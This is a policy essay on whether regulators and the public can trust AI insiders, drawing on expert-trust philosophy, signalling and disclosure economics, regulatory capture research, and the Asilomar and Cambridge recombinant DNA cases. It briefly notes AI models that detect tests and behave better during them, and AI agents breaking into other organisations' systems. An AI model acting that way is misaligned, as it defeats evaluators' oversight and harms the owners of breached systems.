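Insiders disagree about the dangers of AI, so anyone who defers to them has to decide which ones to trust. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon quit a well-paid job at Anthropic to warn that AI might end humanity. Within days, four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development. Huang, however, has played down the danger of runaway AI. They cannot all be right, and most people cannot check the technical evidence themselves.

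Philosophers know this as the novice's problem, from Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, who asked how a layperson should choose between rival experts. Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that the experts give, including how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who are qualified to assess experts think of them, which includes their credentials
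- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought that a novice who cannot follow the technical premises of an argument may still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other avoids them, though quick replies may only reflect practice in debating. Much of the argument over the September warnings was about the people who gave them, which left novices little to judge by. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that these people are sincere but tells readers that this is no reason to believe them, and he writes much more about their subculture than about their evidence.

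Karpf's main point is that practically all AI safety researchers belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, and that its members have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, a hundred of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Several warnings from one close-knit group may therefore be worth little more than a single warning. But people with friends in common haven't necessarily copied each other, and a researcher who has examined a model's behaviour directly adds evidence that a follower would not. Agreement among investors and executives who reassure each other that the danger is exaggerated should count for less for the same reason.

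Karpf also says that these insiders do not want governments to regulate the industry, or at most want them to enforce accords its leaders have reached, but that is too sweeping. Robinson called for "hard law" after leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases.

Interests are easier for a novice to see, but people on every side of this debate have them. Coxon gave up a good salary, which would normally make a warning more credible, but Karpf expected Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes the companies' position as more awkward. Anthropic's leaders warned that their product might destroy humanity while investors waited for the company to seek $100 billion from a share sale. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei's proposals for regulation were sincere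 and would also be good for Anthropic's business. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown could preserve the leading developers' advantage. Huang also has an interest in reassuring people, because his company sells chips to developers, who would need fewer of them in a slowdown.

A novice looking for a judge with no stake in the technology may struggle to find one. Olson found that critics also doubted the independence of safety research organisations, because many of these organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders concerned about human extinction.

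Credentials do not settle the matter, because distinguished computer scientists are on both sides. A doctorate in machine learning is also better evidence of a person's ability to build models than of their ability to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A novice cannot look up an official consensus, as they can on climate change. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American regulators, lists the lack of a single body that could form an expert consensus as one reason AI is hard to regulate.

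The remaining option is to check experts' track records. In Goldman's example, a layperson cannot predict an eclipse but can look for it on the day an astronomer named. Some forecasts about AI can also be checked, though accurate forecasts of AI progress are hard to interpret, for the reasons given earlier. Nobody has a track record on human extinction. A novice could check smaller predictions, which would at least reward people for being specific. For example, they could check who had warned that AI agents would break into other organisations' systems before it started happening in 2026.

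A novice can apply Goldman's criteria to Coxon and Huang, because both have colleagues, critics and financial interests. Rost claims that the criteria "lose their referent" at the frontier because there is no community of rivals to compare the expert with, but the expert in that argument is the AI system itself. Applied to Coxon and Huang, the criteria give only weak results, so telling the public to trust the insiders does not yet tell it whom to believe.

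### Facts and acceptable risks

Some of these disagreements may be about values rather than facts. Two engineers could agree that releasing a model brings a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack and still disagree about whether to release it. Experience building models may help them estimate that chance but, as with Mythos Preview, it doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it.

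In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. The category complicates the boundary between facts and values because it includes both questions of value and questions of fact that are too large or too expensive to settle. One of his examples was whether a small dose of radiation, 150 millirems, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. He reported that a direct experiment would need about eight billion mice to answer this with 95% confidence. Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to say where science stopped, and that the public had a legitimate part in deciding the questions beyond that point.

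AI raises questions of this type too. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million requests. If it never fails in *n* independent trials, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so they would need about three million trials without a failure. Short requests to a model are much cheaper than mice, and a well-funded evaluator could run that many. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers invent new methods, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it. Repeating the same trials solves neither problem, so anyone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe is relying partly on judgement, whether or not they built the model.

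Some philosophers object that nobody can separate facts from values this neatly. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence is never conclusive, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not faulty. An evaluator who reports that an AI model cannot help anyone make a weapon has made the same kind of decision, by choosing when to stop trying to get such help from it.

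Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let whoever makes the decision consider the stakes. Collins and Evans give a similar example, in which they imagine that strong gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. Physicists who had found no good evidence of such strong waves should not change their minds just because lives were now at stake. But they might describe their remaining doubt as too small to justify more physics research, yet large enough to justify some caution. Collins and Evans call the argument over what is true the technical phase of a decision, and the argument over what to do about it the political phase. They think the public interest belongs mostly in the political phase, where people without technical expertise have a proper say. In the 1970s, a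 board of citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took on a question about what to do in the case of genetic research.

Jeffrey's reply does not remove values completely. Rudner had already pointed out that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, and someone still has to choose which dangers to test for. An evaluator can publish its choices, such as how many attempts the testers made and what they counted as success, so that someone who fears the danger more can ask for a stricter test. If Rudner is right, this matters most when the evaluator works for the developer. An insider's technical findings would then include the insider's own view of which risks are worth taking, and the public would have more reason to examine them closely.

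### Deference to computer scientists

Governments have often asked technologists to answer both kinds of question. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, complained that officials treated AI policy as a subject for computer scientists. The White House's National AI Advisory Committee had 22 members who were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives, and only four with nontechnical backgrounds. Every member of the national security commission that Schmidt had chaired was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. Although the industry complains that officials are ignorant, officials in Washington had been taking a good deal of their advice from the industry and its academic colleagues.

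Mittelsteadt's main example was a task force on a proposed national research resource, which would give researchers and students computing power and data. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report explained in detail how to run the resource, but spent only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve, which was whether the cost of computing keeps people outside the big companies from developing AI. That is a question for economists, and according to Mittelsteadt, market research had found that in most cases the cost does not keep them out.

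That finding looks doubtful now, at least for people who study frontier models. METR and Redwood Research relied on OpenAI's credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. But the criticism of the task force holds even if its members guessed correctly, because they designed a solution without examining the problem.

Mittelsteadt accepted that most government bodies had too little technical expertise and wanted them to have more, but he objected to putting technologists alone in charge. If a government responds to Schmidt by filling a testing centre with machine-learning researchers, the centre may become very good at measuring what a model can do, but it will still need economists, doctors and lawyers to work out what those abilities mean outside the laboratory.

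## What a regulator can learn from a firm with a stake in the answer

An official who has no testing centre can still ask the company that built the model. The company is the most likely to know the answer, but it also has an interest in how the official uses that answer. Economists have worked out how much an official in that position can expect to learn, and part of their answer supports Schmidt's conclusion better than his own arguments do.

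### Advice from a biased expert

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed advice from an expert who wants a slightly different decision from the person taking the advice. The expert knows a fact that the decision-maker needs and can send any message without penalty. Nobody can check the message, and each side knows what the other wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the fact falls in, rather than its exact value. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the decision-maker can learn.

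Suppose a regulator has to decide how strict the safeguards on a new AI model should be, on a scale from 0, the lightest rule the public could need, to 1, the strictest. The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale, and only the developer knows it. The regulator's loss is the square of its error, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1. The developer always wants a rule 0.1 laxer than the public needs, but it still wants strict safeguards when the public needs them. If the public needs 0.9, the developer wants 0.8, perhaps because an accident would hurt its business too.

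A regulator that knows nothing should choose 0.5, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. It could ask the developer for the exact figure, but a developer whose model needs 0.6 would say 0.5. Expecting this, the regulator would add 0.1 to whatever it heard. The developer would then subtract 0.2, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the figure.

A vaguer answer can still be believable. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the regulator responds to "low" with a rule of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85. If the public needs 0.7, the developer wants 0.6, which is halfway between the two rules, so it doesn't mind which it gets. It prefers to say "low" if the public needs less than 0.7 and "high" if the public needs more. When the regulator hears "low", it can therefore infer that the right level is between 0 and 0.7, and its best response is the midpoint, 0.35.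 When it hears "high", it can infer that the level is between 0.7 and 1, and its best response is 0.85. Neither side can gain by changing what it does. The average loss is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031.

Asking the developer removes more than half of the regulator's loss, but the answers are crude. A model that needs a rule of 0.69 gets one of 0.35, about half as strict as it should be. The developer cannot credibly be more precise, because in this example each range has to be 0.4 shorter than the one below it, which is four times the bias. Three ranges would need lengths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and a length cannot be negative. If the bias is 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, and the regulator learns nothing from the developer's answer.

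The developer also loses when the regulator can't believe its claims, because the rules it faces end up, on average, further from what it wants. So even a self-interested developer has a reason to look for ways to make its claims believable.

### Asking or handing over the decision

The regulator could also let the developer set the rule instead of asking for advice. Every rule would then be 0.1 too lax, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.01, about a third of the loss from asking. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that someone who depends on a better-informed agent does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uncertainty.

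This is a better argument for self-policing than the one about ignorant officials. It works even if the officials are clever, provided the developers are only slightly selfish. If the developer wants rules 0.3 laxer than the public needs, asking it is useless, and the regulator can do no better than choosing 0.5 blindly, with a loss of 0.083. Letting the developer decide is worse, with a loss of 0.3², or 0.09. Nobody has measured a real developer's bias on a scale like this, and much of the disagreement about self-policing may come from different guesses about it.

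The regulator can keep part of the decision by setting a minimum in advance and letting the developer choose any rule that meets it. In this example the best minimum happens to equal the bias, so a regulator facing a bias of 0.3 should forbid anything below 0.3. The table gives the average loss to the public.

| What the regulator does | Developer wants 0.1 less | Developer wants 0.3 less |
|---|---|---|
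| Decides without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Asks the developer | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Lets the developer decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Lets the developer decide above the best minimum | 0.009 | 0.054 |

To set that minimum, the regulator needs only a rough idea of how far the developer's interests differ from the public's, not knowledge of the particular AI model.

A regulator could also keep a veto, but Dessein found that this usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer that needs an official's approval for each proposal has a reason to propose whatever will pass, even if the facts call for something else. A minimum avoids some of this because the regulator commits to it before hearing from the developer. Anthropic had no such minimum to meet when it released Fable 5.

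If the regulator can run its own test, it doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. With a bias of 0.1, a public test beats both asking and delegating only if its mean squared error is below 0.01, which means its typical error must be smaller than the developer's bias. A new testing centre might not be that accurate. With a bias of 0.3, any informative test beats both, though it needs a mean squared error below 0.054 to beat delegation with a minimum. So mediocre public testers could still be worth paying for if the developer's interests are far from the public's.

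### Catastrophes, ignorance and reputation

The example treats rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax by the same amount as equally bad, which is hard to accept if a lax rule could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a rule that is too lax does the public *k* times as much harm, while the developer still wants a rule 0.1 less strict. When *k* reaches 16, the developer's answers give the regulator no information. When it passes about 23, the regulator does better to impose a strict rule of about 0.83 blindly than to let the developer decide. A ratio of 23 to 1 is not extreme if a lax rule could lead to mass deaths and a strict one delays a product by a few weeks. But strict rules can also keep good defensive tools from the people who need them, as happened when Fable and Mythos went offline. A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, but a company cannot lose more than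 it is worth, so it may still fear one less than the public does.

The bias may also grow with the danger. *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* models a case in which the loss from delegating rises in proportion to the uncertainty instead of staying fixed. For a wide class of probability distributions, widening the range of possible outcomes then never makes delegating better than asking. This could matter for AI if developers most want to sell the models whose dangers are hardest to estimate.

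Crawford and Sobel's expert knows the truth exactly, but AI developers often don't, especially about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. If a developer's estimates are typically off by 0.2, the average loss from letting it decide is 0.05 instead of 0.01, and a public test is better if it brings the loss below 0.05.

Their expert also gives advice only once, whereas developers deal with the same officials at every release. If officials catch a developer misleading them, it will find it harder to get its next model approved. Trust was already low when the Fable dispute began, after Anthropic had added organisations to the agreed list of Mythos users. But a developer's reputation suffers only if the truth comes out, and a company can keep a near miss on its own machines secret. Concern for reputation is also a weak protection against a disaster that happens only once.

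A regulator can also ask other companies. Rivals have a strong incentive to point out the flaws in each other's models, although they may all want lax rules for the industry.

### Claims that a regulator can check

Much of the difficulty goes away if the regulator can check what the developer tells it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most economic theories of communication into two kinds. In the first, which includes Crawford and Sobel's work, the expert can say anything. In the second, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began separately in 1981, the expert can withhold information but cannot lie, because the other side can verify whatever the expert discloses.

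Grossman and Milgrom found that withholding information tends to fail when anyone can verify what is published. Suppose four developers have each measured what share of attacks their safeguards block, and the results are 99%, 95%, 80% and 50%. If all four stay silent, a regulator that knows the spread of results will treat each of them as average, which is 81%. The two best developers can improve on that by publishing, so they do. The regulator now knows that the silent ones average 65%, so the developer with 80% publishes as well. The regulator can then infer that the last developer's result is 50%.

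The regulator in this story assumes the worst about developers that keep quiet, without ordering anyone to disclose anything. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) asks readers to imagine an investor watching a company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Even if all of it is true, the investor should wonder what the officers left out. An official at an AI launch is in much the same position.

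This reasoning fails if the regulator cannot tell whether a developer ran the test, because a developer with a bad result can pretend to have none. Suppose results are evenly spread from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest, and only half of developers have run the test. The developers that haven't would score 50 on average, so the regulator cannot assume the worst about everyone who stays silent. The cut-off for publishing works out at about 41. Developers with higher scores publish them, and those with lower scores stay silent, so the regulator treats them, like the untested developers, as if they had scored 41. If 90% of developers have run the test, the cut-off falls to 24, but developers still hide the results of the most dangerous models.

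A developer may also choose not to test. Milgrom considered whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing and reporting are costly. An AI developer might reasonably skip a test if it would have to publish a bad result but nobody would ask about a missing one. It could also run a test ten times and publish only the best result, which would be true but misleading.

Mandatory testing closes most of these gaps. If the law requires every developer to run a certain test, the regulator knows that a result exists and can treat a failure to report it as a sign that it was bad. If developers also have to register each test before they run it, as drug companies submit their trial protocols, they cannot drop the runs that went badly without the regulator noticing. Choosing the test takes knowledge of the field, but anyone with the list of registered tests can see that a result is missing.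 The state laws that require developers to provide summaries of risk without the underlying data leave the regulator with claims that it cannot check.

### When checking takes less skill

A regulator that relies on disclosure doesn't have to build an AI model and may not have to design the test. It does have to recognise a sound result, but checking a claim seems to take less expertise than producing it. Amazon's researchers had to discover their jailbreak, whereas anyone with access to Fable and their prompts could have confirmed that it worked.

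That example is favourable because one successful demonstration proves that something *is* possible. Developers more often want to convince officials that something is *not* possible, such as a model helping an amateur make a weapon. They can show officials a long list of failed attempts, but officials have to know whether the attempts were any good, as with the earlier model that failed forty times. Judging this takes the same kind of skill as running the test, and perhaps more, since officials have to think of attempts the developer didn't make.

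A regulator can check parts of such a claim with less work. Suppose a developer has 5,000 transcripts of attempts and graded 5% of them wrongly. A random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong grade. Whoever checks the sample must be able to recognise a wrong grade, but that is easier than running 5,000 attempts. The regulator can learn from the sample whether the developer described its tests accurately, but not whether they were the right tests.

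A regulator that checks a developer's claims, however well, is still working on the claims the developer chose to make. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024) that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military knows the numbers better and can always produce more of them. A regulator that spends a year verifying a developer's figures on hacking may never ask whether the developer should be selling to police forces. Expertise helps officials check those figures, but they don't need it to ask about sales to the police.

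So the inference is sound for demonstrations of danger, comparisons between models already on sale, and records of what a developer did. It is weakest for claims of safety, which are the claims a developer most wants others to believe. A regulator that intends to rely on those claims needs people who can test AI models themselves.

### How an industry captures its regulator

So far we have assumed that the regulator wants what the public needs. But a regulator can drift towards serving the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson quotes this line in arguing for fewer rules on new technology.

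The usual explanation is that a few companies have a lot to gain from a rule while the people who pay for it each lose very little. If a rule costs 100 million households a dollar each and brings five companies $20 million each, the companies will all hire lobbyists, and hardly any household will write a letter. Stigler's followers mostly had in mind rules that keep competitors out, but an industry can also lobby for weak rules or none. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* gives the example of the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which relaxed limits on media ownership after big telecoms companies spent more than $50 million on lobbying.

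Information capture works through a regulator's dependence on industry for facts and analysis. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described it in 2010 as a problem of volume. As *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises the idea, well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information, which an agency has to deal with but a small charity cannot afford to. Von Knebel also counts the opposite tactic as information capture, in which companies show the regulator only the evidence that suits them.

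James Kwak, another legal scholar, described cultural capture in a 2014 account of financial regulation. Regulators may come to see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or feel loyal to those they know well. They may then sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public, even if no one has paid them.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a captured regulator can serve the public better than a loyal one that can only ask the developer. Once the regulator wants exactly what the developer wants, the developer has no reason to mislead it. With a bias of 0.1, the captured regulator learns the whole truth and sets every rule 0.1 too lax, for a public loss of 0.01, compared with 0.031 under the loyal regulator. With a bias of 0.3, the captured regulator does worse than a loyal one that knows nothing, so the result is not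 an argument for capture. But it does show that a regulator's loyalty is worth little if it has no way of finding things out for itself.

### Interviews about capture in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts to find out whether anything like this was happening in AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with people at European and British think tanks. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

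| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
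| Status | 7 | Promoting the views of "the builders" over those of other experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. The interviewees named 14 goals that regulation should serve, so they might not have agreed on what counted as harm. Most of them feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI rules to affect competition, which was Stigler's classic worry, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

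Schmidt's argument appears in these interviews as one of the methods of influence. An expert at a technical research organisation said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss experts outside the industry as old and out of date, and promote builders who "understand what it takes to actually build stuff" and are therefore not worried. The argument may still be true, but officials keep hearing it from people who gain if officials believe it, and it lowers the standing of anyone who might contradict those people.

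The information channel also shows why checkable disclosure fails in practice. One interviewee said companies claimed not to know how their data suppliers treated workers. An official who hears this cannot tell whether a company never checked or is withholding bad findings.

The counts call for some caution because people recognise more methods from a list than they would bring up unprompted, and because the sample was small and not random. The study also covers a period when the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. None of the interviewees suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought financial regulators had with banks, but there were hardly any AI regulators at the time.

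### Later evidence

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of them. They also found ten cases of the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France.

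The total of 249 is weak evidence of how far capture has gone, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure its extent. Their list of mechanisms includes hyping a technology and playing down its risks, which companies can do without changing any rules. They also drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection about regulation and capture, so those articles were likely to contain examples, and all 25 did. Careful readers evidently disagree about what capture looks like. Two people read each article, and at first they agreed completely on only 21 and had no mechanism in common on 35, though they settled these differences by discussion.

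Their review of earlier research cites one analysis of *The New York Times*' coverage of AI, which found that 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. The coverage presented the industry representatives as experts and the others as sceptics.

Wagner's flood of technical information is easier to look for because American agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses.

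This is good evidence against one version of the worry, though citations are an imperfect measure of technical information. A company can make extensive engineering claims of its own without citing anyone. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, so the best-informed ones may not need to write a comment.

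The interviews support this. Withholding information came up as a method of influence in nine of them, and information overload in only one. If that is still true, information capture in AI mostly happens through withholding, and officials would gain more from legal rights to see test results than from extra staff to read submissions.

### Whether public experts stay independent

One objection to building up public expertise is that industry can capture experts too. People who can test frontier models have few possible employers outside government, and most of those employers are the developers whose models they test. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was known as a critic of the technology industry, later joined the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies have also helped pay for technical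 staff in government, and one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that giving congressional offices more technical expertise makes them less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The remark alone doesn't establish whether this is because the staff recognise bad ideas or because they have absorbed the industry's view.

The research on revolving doors is mixed. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later take jobs in industry become more favourable to it in their last year in office. But some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give an ambitious official a reason to be strict and competent. Banning such moves would make it harder to recruit the few people who have the skills.

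Panels of outside experts can be just as vulnerable to industry influence. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group had proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, but removed them from its guidelines.

Groups outside the AI industry might also try to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, all of which might press a central regulator to protect them. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Pressure from different groups could make a regulator too strict on some uses of AI and too lax on others, so the errors would not necessarily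 cancel out.

Von Knebel repeats Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, and weak capture, under which regulation achieves less than it could but may still be worth having. Dickinson takes the risk of capture as a reason to make fewer rules about technology, but only strong capture supports that conclusion.

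Capture is also an awkward objection for anyone who wants developers to police themselves. A regulator that completely shares a developer's views will set the rules the developer would have set anyway, so the public is worse off than under self-policing only if the regulator causes some further harm, such as shutting out competitors or giving the public false confidence. False confidence is the more serious danger for a body that tests AI models. If hospitals and banks relax their own precautions because a government laboratory has passed a model, a captured laboratory could leave them less safe than they would be with no laboratory.

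Weak public bodies are probably easier to capture than strong ones. Von Knebel concludes that understaffed regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee for information and staff, as American aviation officials relied on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. An evaluator with its own computing budget and a legal right to the test results can act against a developer's wishes, and the public can check whether it ever does.

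## How insiders and outsiders judged earlier technologies

In the past half-century or so, molecular biologists, reactor engineers and aircraft makers in the United States have all known far more about their technologies than the officials overseeing them, as AI developers do now. In different cases, the scientists themselves, a group of city residents, a government agency and a manufacturer's own employees had to decide how far to rely on these insiders.

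### The biologists' rules at Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan, he telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment after asking other colleagues. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes what followed. Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

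By 1973 biologists had an enzyme that cut DNA so that pieces from different organisms would stick together, forming recombinant DNA. Those who heard about it at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and it turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second spliced in DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

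The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume. The organisers wanted people who worked in the field or had special knowledge of it, and Berg drew up the final guest list. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves, but the attendees never formally discussed it.

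The participants knew a great deal about genes but less about disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled microbes that could cause an epidemic. They admitted, with some embarrassment, that probably none of them had enough experience with such microbes. They couldn't look up the dangers either, because they had stopped doing the experiments most likely to reveal them.

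The scientists decided to match the precautions to their best guess at the hazard. Physical containment meant using special equipment and rooms to keep microbes inside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, also pressed for biological containment, which meant using microbes too weak to survive if they escaped. The scientists argued a lot about the details. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped call for the pause. A day later, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

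The rules look cautious now. In 1977 scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to turn into a dangerous one, and the NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. None of the harms discussed at Asilomar had appeared by 1991. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the participants by what they could not have known. Given what they knew, it was reasonable to start with strict rules and loosen them as evidence came in.

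Asilomar is therefore a fair example of insiders setting workable limits, but the biologists had some advantages over a company that regulates itself. They and their staff would have been the first people infected by anything that escaped. They might have lost a discovery to a delay, but not billions of dollars. Because the NIH funded so much of the research, a laboratory that ignored the rules risked losing its grants.

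### The Cambridge review board

The people who lived near these laboratories had no part in the agreement. In June 1976, as the NIH was about to publish its full guidelines, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1 to P4, the strictest. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work and decided to set up a review board, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported.

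The City of Cambridge (1976) let its city manager, James Sullivan, choose the members, and he explained in a letter to the council why he had not picked scientists. He wrote that the issue had come before the city because scientists disagreed about it, and that it would be extremely hard to find any who knew the subject and had not already made up their minds. He also saw a problem in letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He did not want a mixture of supporters and opponents either, because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

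Sullivan named nine residents. The city's health commissioner took the chair, and the others were:

- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker
- a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital
- a structural engineer
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who studied urban development

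None of the board's members had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper. But two were doctors and two were nurses, so the board knew more about infection than a typical lay group would, and perhaps more than some of the people at Asilomar. The health commissioner gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

The board ran itself like a jury and heard both sides. Over about four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Park and Thacher (1977) reported in *Dealing With Experts* that the witnesses included NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, and laboratory technicians. Members could also hire consultants, see the plans for P3 laboratories, and ask for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts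 Institute of Technology (MIT).

Krimsky wrote afterwards that scientists who called the research free of risk had often argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, or drawn broad conclusions from a small amount of data. Some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in an ordinary laboratory. A person can raise that objection without knowing how to splice a gene, but the person who ran the tests has to be there to answer it.

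In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. The council voted nine to none on 7 February 1977 to make almost all of these law. The table gives the main additions in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

| Subject | What Cambridge added to the federal guidelines |
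|---|---|
| Enforcement | Fines of $200 a day and possible closure for any laboratory in the city that broke the rules |
| Universities' safety committees | Seats for technicians and for at least one community member with no ties to the university |
| P3 experiments | Weakened microbes certified to at least EK2, a federal grade of biological containment |
| New organisms | Tests for resistance to common antibiotics |
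| Laboratory workers | Attempts to detect escaped organisms in their bodies, and a report to the city on any unusual illness |
| Outside checks | A city committee to review every proposal and visit the laboratories |
| The most hazardous experiments | A ban on anything that needed more than P3 and EK2 |

*The Harvard Crimson* called these rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones, while Park and Thacher thought them significantly stricter. Both descriptions are fair. The board kept the federal system for sorting experiments by risk, which took specialists to design. Most of its additions would help people outside a laboratory find out if something had gone wrong inside. The board also noticed that the federal guidelines did not cover private industry and recommended extending them to it.

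The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard professors on opposite sides of the debate over the research, were both impressed by the board, and Wald praised the members' "sober judgement". As with Asilomar, some of the precautions probably turned out to be unnecessary. They did not drive the research away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, still required all recombinant DNA work to follow the federal guidelines.

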